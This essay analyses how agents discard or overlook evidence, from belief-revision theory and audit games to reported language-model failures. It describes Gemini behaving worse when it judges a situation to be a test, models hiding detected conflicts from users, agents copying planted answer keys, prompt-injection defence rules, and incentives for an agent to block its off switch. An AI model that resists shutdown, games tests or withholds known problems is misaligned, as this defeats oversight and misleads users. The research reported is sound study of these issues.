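*Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2014) deals with a series of reports that cannot all be true. An agent alternates between acting and observing, and uses later observations to correct its beliefs about the initial state. For example, the agent dips what it believes is litmus paper into a liquid. Litmus paper would turn red in an acid and blue in a base, but this paper stays white. The agent should conclude that it never had litmus paper and that it still does not know what the liquid is.

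When the observations conflict, the agent ranks them by reliability and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the sets of observations that fit its record of past actions and would stop fitting if it restored any observation it had left out.
2. It chooses the set that keeps the most reliable observations.
3. It revises its beliefs about the starting situation to fit that set.
4. It works out what its actions would have led to from there.

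If two sets tie, a cautious agent can keep both possibilities open.

This ranking lets one good source overrule any number of slightly worse ones. Suppose the controller's best thermometer, which is right 90% of the time, reads "cold". Three others, each right 80% of the time and with independent errors, read "warm", and nothing has happened that could have changed the temperature. Hunter and Delgrande's method keeps the "cold" reading and discards the other three, but conditionalisation gives a probability of 0.64 that the store is warm. Hunter and Delgrande mention an alternative that discards as few observations as possible. It would give the better answer here, but it would also let three poor thermometers overrule an excellent one.

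Hunter and Delgrande also assume that actions never fail. Suppose that in the controller's model, emergency cooling always makes the store cold. If the controller runs the cooling and the thermometer still reads "warm", it has to discard the reading, because no starting temperature could have led to a warm store. It cannot consider that the cooling unit may have broken down. Bacchus and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing for errors in actions as well as in sensors, so a robot trying to move 0.7 metres may move 0.8.

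### Sources that respond to scrutiny

Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, shows that someone who receives information can gain by not always learning whether its source is reliable, even if finding out is free. This is because a person who provides information, unlike a thermometer, may behave differently if they expect an investigation. The strategic reasons for ignorance in bidding and investment also depend on how other people react.

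In Habu's example, an investor is deciding whether to buy an asset that has a 0.3 chance of being good. The investor wants to buy it only if it is good, but the seller wants to sell it either way. The seller publicly chooses one of three ways to appraise the asset. All three always rate a good asset "good". The strict method never gives a bad asset that rating, the medium method does so one time in seven, and the lax method three times in seven.

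There is also a 0.2 chance that the seller is unreliable and can change the result to "good". The investor can audit the seller to find out, but the audit provides no direct information about the asset.

| Investor's policy | Chance of a sale with the strict, medium and lax methods | Seller's choice | Investor's chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never audit | 0.44, 0.52, 0 | Medium | 0.78 |
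| Always find out whether the seller is reliable | 0.24, 0.32, 0.48 | Lax | 0.70 |
| Vary the audit with the method | 0.24, 0.16, 0 | Strict | 0.94 |

Always finding out whether the seller is reliable is the worst policy for the investor. Once the investor knows a seller is reliable, even a lax appraisal from that seller is just convincing enough for the investor to buy, so the seller has no reason to choose a stricter one. The investor then has a 0.70 chance of deciding correctly, the same as if they never bought.

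Under the varied policy, the investor is certain to find out whether the seller is reliable only if the seller chooses the strict method. If the seller chooses the medium method, the audit clears a reliable seller half the time but never clears an unreliable one. An uncleared seller's "good" rating means the asset has exactly a 50% chance of being good, and Habu assumes that the investor does not buy in that case. If the seller chooses the lax method, the investor does not audit, and a "good" rating is too weak to justify buying. By learning less about the seller's reliability when the method is less informative, the investor makes those methods unprofitable for the seller.

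The result depends on several assumptions:

- The investor commits to the policy before the seller chooses a method, and the seller knows what it is.
- The investor can see which method the seller chose.
- Both know how likely the seller is to be unreliable, and that the seller always wants a sale.
- The audit is free and can be as revealing or unrevealing as the investor likes.

Commitment is the hardest to achieve, because once the seller has chosen a method, the investor would do better to find out everything. A seller who expects this will choose the lax method. Habu shows more generally that a receiver who cannot commit gains nothing from being able to investigate. One solution is to hire an auditor who partly wants the seller to fail and partly wants the investor to do well. Habu compares this to courts that leave cross-examination to a witness's opponents.

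The policy also becomes less effective as the seller becomes more trustworthy. If the chance that the seller is unreliable is 0.1, the investor has to make the strict method more attractive by sometimes failing to expose an unreliable seller. If the chance is 0.05, even that is not enough, and the investor does best with the medium method.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about messages. A receiver may benefit from seeing a strategic sender's message less clearly, because this can lead the sender to reveal more. But if the message does not depend on how clearly the receiver will see it, seeing it more clearly is never worse. The controller therefore has no reason of this kind to avoid learning whether its thermometer works.

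A strategic opponent can also cancel out the benefit of a better defence. In Ball and colleagues' model, when the attacker can choose how many malicious messages to send, a better filter may leave both its operator and the person reading the messages worse off, because the attacker sends more.

### Discounting in a network

Discounting can also slow a group whose members are all honest. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports simulations of scientists comparing two drugs. They all know that drug A helps half of patients. Drug B is slightly better, but the scientists start with random degrees of belief that it is. At each step, each scientist gives the drug they prefer to a group of patients, shares the results with everyone else and updates their beliefs. A run ends in the correct consensus when all the scientists are more than 99% confident that B is better.

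In the original version, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007, the scientists trust each other's results completely. In a variant by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, they put less trust in results from people who disagree with them. If E is a reported result, the listener gives it this probability:

new P(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − old P(E))

Here d is the difference between the two scientists' degrees of belief that B is better, and m is the strength of mistrust. Suppose the listener's degree of belief is 0.3, the reporter's is 0.9, and the listener gave the result a probability of 0.2 before hearing the report. If m is 1, the listener raises that probability to 0.52, then averages the beliefs they would hold if the result were true and if it were false, weighted 0.52 and 0.48. If m is 2, the probability stays at 0.2 and the listener ignores the report.

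The simulations set m to 1, so only a scientist at the opposite extreme would be ignored completely. They also included a weaker discount based on the square of d and a stronger one based on its square root. The table gives the average number of steps to the correct consensus in three of the eight settings.

| Setting | Full trust | Weaker discount | Standard discount | Stronger discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
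| 16 scientists, B better by 0.1 percentage points, 16 patients each | 5,121 | 7,867 | 14,649 | 19,215 |
| 16 scientists, B better by 1 percentage point, 16 patients each | 53 | 78 | 129 | 228 |
| 64 scientists, B better by 1 percentage point, 64 patients each | 5 | 6 | 13 | 22 |

In all eight settings, stronger discounting led to longer delays. These averages include only runs that reached the correct consensus, so they measure how quickly a group finds the truth but not how often it does so. Zollman found that small groups that shared fewer results took longer to agree but were more likely to be right, partly because an early run of unlucky results with B did not lead everyone to abandon it.

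When m is above 1, a group may never agree. O'Connor and Weatherall found that about half of their runs, across all their settings, ended with one camp almost certain that B was better and another that preferred A and ignored the first camp's results. Each scientist in the second camp is in much the same position as the controller that assumed its store was cold, because they distrust a source they disagree with and so continue to disagree with it.

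All the scientists in these simulations report their results truthfully, so discounting anyone's results is a mistake. *Ignorance in Social Networks* acknowledges that discounting might help if some sources were unreliable. The scientists also base their trust on agreement and never check anyone's record. If they instead based the discount on how often each source had been right, they would give honest colleagues' results full weight, whatever those colleagues believed about the drugs.

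## Artificial agents that disregard evidence

The scientists in those simulations discounted each other's results by a formula that a programmer had written. Most AI assistants today are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. They have no such formula for how much to trust a web page or a user. When one disregards evidence, it can be hard to tell whether it had a reason.

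An artificial agent can usefully be said to ignore evidence deliberately if it registers the evidence, treats it as relevant to its task and sets it aside for a reason. It would use the evidence if that reason no longer applied, so the remedy is to change the reason. An agent that sees the evidence but never connects it with its task is inattentive, and needs something to draw its attention to the evidence. Both descriptions can apply whether or not the agent is conscious.

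Whether an agent's ignorance is a fault depends on whether it is judged by the agent's own goals, the accuracy of its beliefs, or what its designers want. Suppose the cold store's controller aims to raise as few alarms as possible. Leaving the thermometer unread would serve that goal, much as the delusion box served some of the agents that could use it, but the controller's forecast would be less accurate and the owner would lose food. If a controller instead discards its stock after every "warm" reading, the owner should want it to go without the thermometer, even though its forecast would be less accurate.

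### Gemini 3 and the date

On November 17, 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3, a day before its release. According to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reprinted, the model would not accept that the year was 2025, because its training data ended in 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. It replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes, and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model checked the headlines he had given it, accepted the date and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

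The model expected the year to be 2024, which was a poor forecast even before Karpathy showed it any evidence. Companies release models months after the training data end, and people go on using them for a year or more. A model that took this into account would think the year was probably later than the last year in its data.

The model also gave Karpathy's material no weight. Some discounting was reasonable, since people try to trick language models and can forge uploads. But few users would forge a whole set of articles, images and search results to mislead a model about the date. Suppose a model is 20 times as likely to see such a set if the year is 2025 as if it is 2024.

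| Probability of "2025" before seeing the material | If the model treats the material as worthless | If the model uses a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that correcting either mistake could have stopped the model from insisting on 2024. At 0.51 it would still have been unsure, and it would have been sensible to ask for a way to check.

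The "dead giveaways" suggest how the model kept its expectation. A flaw in an image is evidence of forgery only if it is more common in forged images than in genuine ones, and these images were genuine. The model seems to have assumed the year when it judged them, just as the controller assumed its store was cold whenever it assessed the thermometer.

It was reasonable for the model to trust its own search more than Karpathy's uploads, because a user can't easily tamper with results the model fetches itself. That justifies giving the search results more weight, but not completely rejecting the headlines when Karpathy uploaded them and then completely accepting them when the search returned them.

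This is one of the clearer cases of deliberate disregard, because the model recognized that the evidence was relevant and gave a reason for rejecting it. The reason was bad, so the episode is better described as mistaken discounting than as deliberate ignorance. The mistake made the model less accurate and less useful to Karpathy. Google presumably wants its models to be suspicious of forgeries, but less so than this model was.

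### Treating the present as fiction

Users had reported similar behaviour in an earlier model, in a thread on Google's developer forum called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. One user shared a security-camera picture, and the model responded that the year on it was wrong. The user played along until the model accepted that it was living in April 2024 and receiving information from someone in 2025. This explanation let it accept the picture without giving up its belief about the date, which resembles the form of immunization in which people reinterpret an expectation to protect it. Another user found that the web version gave the right date but the developer version did not, and a reply explained that the web version has tools for looking up the date.

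A search tool only partly solves the problem. In early 2026, users who read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning found that it often described search results about real events as satire, a simulation or a test. It usually gave a reasonable answer anyway, by treating the results as true within a hypothetical scenario, but its reasoning was inaccurate and wasted time.

Mistaking the real world for a test could also make a model less careful. Google DeepMind researchers report in *models may behave worse when eval aware* that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions in tests even when it has worked out that the situation is artificial. In some cases, this reasoning made such actions more common. Gemini typically took the situation to be a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or a simulation without consequences. A model that reached the same conclusion about a real situation might behave the same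 way.

Telling a model the date may correct only part of its behaviour. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's current year in two ways. The first was the model's answer when asked directly. The second was the earliest year for which the model preferred the present or future tense when continuing phrases such as "In 1960 there". In models trained to follow instructions, both measures were within a year of the end of the training data.

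The researchers then told models that it was a different year, trying each year from 1900 to 2250. A small model that they had trained with the year in its instructions reported the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. A much larger model did best on tenses, but they matched the stated year only about half the time, even though it always reported that year correctly. A model can therefore report one year while an older expectation still influences how it writes. However, most of the years tested were far from any that a real user would need, and the small model's tenses did match when the stated year was 2029.

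### Solutions left in plain sight

Gemini 3 gave a reason for rejecting what it saw. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often don't use valuable information and give no reason. The researchers took three standard tests for AI agents and planted a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. In two of the tests, this was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the third test, it was a command that the help page described as returning the complete solution to the task. The agents attempted each task ten times.

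| Test | Attempts in which agents saw the solution | Attempts in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models, and "used" includes merely opening the file. The largest gap was in AppWorld, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the help page in 97.5% of attempts and ran the command in 0.5%.

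Ignoring the solution was irrational given the agents' goal of completing the task. gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts without a planted solution, and about 82% when its instructions told it to find and run one. Even if it had thought there was only a 10% chance that the file was genuine, opening it would have taken one command and raised the expected success rate to about 48%.

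To find out why agents did not use the solutions they saw, Engländer and colleagues had another language model classify what each agent wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, as percentages of the attempts in which it saw the solution but did not use it.

| Reaction | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0 | 96.8 | 78.3 |
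| Mentioned it but made no plan to look | 44.6 | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| Suspected a trap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Planned to look but did not | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

At most about 5% of the agents ignored the solution deliberately, counting those that suspected a trap or preferred their own approach. An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it, but further experiments also point to inattention. In one, the researchers sent gpt-oss-120b a message when it found the solution, asking it to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant. This raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53% of Terminal-Bench attempts. More reasoning also raised use, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. An agent avoiding the file on purpose would have no obvious reason to open it more often after thinking for longer.

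Giving the file a name that told the agent to read it first did not help. Adding a dedicated tool for editing files improved performance on SWE-Bench but made agents less likely to use the solutions they saw. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool follow familiar routines without examining their surroundings. Three kinds of extra training meant to make agents more curious did not increase their use of solutions either.

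Designers may have mixed feelings about the result because they want agents to notice useful information, but an agent that copies an answer key can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The prompt that led to the most use of planted solutions also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, which had none. This suggests that paying attention to their surroundings also helps agents do honest work.

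### Beliefs that outlast an observation

An agent may also fail to believe what it has just observed. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language models that carry out household tasks in simulated, text-only worlds. In one example, an agent reads that a knife is on the countertop, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search for one.

The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured the agents' beliefs about the relevant fact at three points. Each time, they added a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key was in a box, to the record of what had happened and measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". They then subtracted the model's preference when given the same question without the record.

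| Point in time | Agent's belief, on average |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Close to neutral |
| After the action but before seeing its result | Strongly wrong |
| After seeing the result | Slightly less wrong |

The agents had formed an expectation of what their action would do, and the observation barely changed it. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the record, the agents formed correct beliefs and completed more tasks, so they were able to use the information. Nothing suggests that they had decided to reject it. The researchers chose cases in which the agents had already overlooked something, so the measurements describe what happens in such failures but do not show how common they are.

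Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down what it expected its action to do, compare that with what it observed, and write a new summary of the situation. This keeps its expectation separate from its belief, so a disagreement between them becomes visible. The method raised success rates by about 3 percentage points on average when the researchers only changed the agents' instructions, and by about 10 points when they also trained the agents to use it. The biggest gain was on unfamiliar science tasks, where a small model's success rate rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

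Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the improvement. In one comparison, agents told to reflect several times succeeded 46.3% of the time, while agents using Estimate-Verify-Update wrote less and succeeded 49.8%. It is less clear that prediction explains the improvement, because in the paper's formula the agent has already seen the new observation when it writes its "expectation" and could be adjusting the expectation to fit.

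*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports another possible case of rigid beliefs. The older model GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines, and its risk ratings hardly changed from round to round. On average, it rated a machine that paid out half the time only about 6 points out of 100 fairer than one that paid out 35% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because even the version of the model that played longest averaged 37 rounds, and that many results typically favour the true payout rate over the other by only five or six to one.

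### When memory and documents disagree

A language model can make the opposite of Gemini 3's mistake by believing a false document that contradicts a fact it learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then used a language model to write realistic documents supporting a wrong answer to each question.

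When the models read one of these documents before a multiple-choice question, they usually chose the wrong answer the document supported. Across this and two older sets of questions, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later relative of the model that rejected genuine news, behaved more like the open models and accepted false documents fairly readily.

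Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open models also mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. This is closer to deliberate disregard than most of the failures in these experiments, because the model detects a problem and then doesn't tell the user about it. It is unclear whether the model has a reason for leaving it out.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks, such as writing a leaflet based on one of the documents. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This is partly reasonable, since a plausible document deserves more weight than an absurd one. But users are least likely to notice plausible errors, and a model could warn them in a sentence. The proprietary models tested have since been succeeded by newer ones, which may behave differently.

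Earlier results also depend heavily on how convincing the text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes one experiment in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped names in a passage. In another, models followed the text 96% of the time when it argued fluently for a different answer. In a third, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when plausible text contradicted its stored knowledge.

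Models can also keep an outdated answer after a search has returned the correct one. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. In one test, they told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes.

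This was not typical, because the models answered between 86% and 95% of direct questions correctly when they could search. But they often relied on the short extracts in the search results. Across seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. These models were exploring but stopped too early, since opening one more page takes little effort.

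Models may open pages more often for some questions than for others, so that comparison alone does not show that opening pages prevents errors. A direct test on 50 claims about sport is more convincing. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when Walters and colleagues gave it the page. For a smaller model, qwen3-8b, errors fell only from 16 to 8.

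In further tests, the researchers gave qwen3-8b both an outdated claim about a player's club and the player's current page, and examined the model's internal calculations. When it answered wrongly, the new club was usually ahead until the last stages, when the old one overtook it. The model had taken in the page, but an older association was stronger. This looks like competition between two signals, with no sign of a decision to ignore one. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, also points to interference from old knowledge. Even when given the relevant information, models did worse on facts that had changed than on facts that were new to them.

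These results don't show how much a model should trust documents in general. A model that always relied on its memory would do well with Luo and colleagues' false documents and badly with Walters and colleagues' changed facts. Pham and Tran (2026) prove in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule for choosing between memory and documents can be best everywhere if the right choice depends on how often the documents are correct. The model also needs to estimate how reliable each source is.

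For example, suppose a model's memory and a document disagree about a fact. Each is right with some probability, and their errors are independent. In Pham and Tran's scoring, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and declining to answer earns 0, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

| Memory is right | Document is right | Document is right, given that they disagree | Memory is right, given that they disagree | Best response |
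|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 64% | 29% | Follow the document |
| 80% | 60% | 23% | 62% | Follow memory |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 1% | Follow the document |
| 70% | 70% | 41% | 41% | Decline to answer |

In the remaining cases, both are wrong. The row with a 10% reliable memory resembles Gemini 3's situation with the date, except that the model treated its memory as nearly certain.

Pham and Tran also show that one cannot tell from the size of a disagreement which source is wrong. One existing method, AdaCAD, gives the text more influence the more it changes the model's prediction. They gave a small Llama model false text with questions it could answer correctly by itself. The model answered wrongly about 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time without it. Pham and Tran's own system, which estimates the reliability of the model's stored knowledge, beat the best existing method by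 up to 26 points out of 100. However, they gave it the proportion of texts that were correct, which a designer would normally have to estimate.

### Ignorance by design

Designers sometimes want an agent to disregard certain instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both tell models to treat instructions in web pages, files and tool outputs as information rather than commands. Otherwise, anyone who could put text in front of an agent could control it.

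An agent can follow such a rule without ignoring any evidence. Suppose the cold store's controller reads an email from a stranger telling it to switch off the cooling tonight because an engineer is coming. The controller should not obey, but it can raise its probability that an engineer is coming, or that someone is trying to spoil the food, and ask the owner. It can use the email to update its forecasts, but not to set its targets. An agent following the rule could also open a file labelled as a solution, as long as it checked the contents before running them.

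The main difficulty is that useful information often takes the form of an instruction. A software project may include a note telling people to run a certain command first, and the user probably wants the agent to run it. An agent that applies the rule too strictly will be less useful. The rule also doesn't protect against false statements. If the email said that the store was cold, a controller could believe it and let the food spoil without following any instruction. Training a model to be wary of text in general might reduce that risk, but could also make it reject surprising truths, as Gemini 3 did.

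A designer can also leave an agent uncertain about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, 2017) describes a robot whose goal is to give a person what they want, but which does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows what they want and chooses well, the robot never expects to lose by letting them decide. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, because the person's choice is free evidence about the robot's goal.

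Suppose the controller is considering whether to discard a suspicious batch of food. Discarding it is worth 10 if the owner would approve and −20 if not, and the controller assigns a 90% probability to approval. Discarding the batch immediately is worth 7 on average. Asking an owner who never makes mistakes is worth 9, because the controller then discards the batch only if the owner approves. Although the designers chose to make the controller uncertain, it gains 2 on average by reducing that uncertainty.

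This approach becomes weaker as the agent learns, because its reason to ask disappears. At first, the controller should ask as long as the owner gives the wrong answer less than about 18% of the time. Once it is 99% sure that the owner would approve, it should go ahead without asking if the owner's error rate is above 2%. That is rational by its own goals, but it could be disastrous if its confidence were misplaced. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programmer's error in describing the possible goals can remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Designers could keep the agent uncertain by preventing it from learning, but it would then have to disregard good evidence about what people want, and would serve them worse.

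Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to disregard the probability of being shut down. An ordinary agent may resist shutdown because it can achieve more by running for longer. Thornley's agents would prefer one outcome to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each running time is.

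We can picture this by giving each running time a fixed weight. Suppose the controller saves food worth 20 if it shuts down at noon and 100 if it runs until evening. The chance of a noon shutdown is 50%, but the controller could reduce it to 10% by spending 5 to block the off switch.

| Option | Ordinary controller | Controller that gives both running times equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | **60** | **60** |
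| Block the switch | 87 − a gain of 27 over leaving it alone | 55 |

Bold figures are for the option that lets people switch the controller off. The ordinary controller would block the switch, while the one with fixed weights would lose 5 by doing so. Thornley's argument relies on resistance always causing some loss, because an agent that lost nothing by blocking the switch would have no preference either way.

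Such an agent is rational, by its own preferences, to disregard the probability. It can still keep an accurate estimate, as long as the estimate does not affect its choices. Kornhauser calls this weak disregard. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins effectively while choosing nearly at random between shorter and longer runs. Success in grid worlds is only limited evidence about much more capable agents.

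Disregarding evidence can also lead the controller to choose a worse plan when a shutdown is likely for ordinary reasons. Suppose one plan saves 50 by noon and 80 by evening, while a slower plan saves 20 by noon and 120 by evening. With equal weights, the controller would choose the slower plan, which scores 70 against 65. If maintenance made a noon shutdown 90% likely, the slower plan would save only 30 on average, compared with 53 for the faster one. The owner could reduce this loss by setting the weights to match the maintenance schedule. The controller would still have no reason to block the switch, as long as nothing it did could change the weights.
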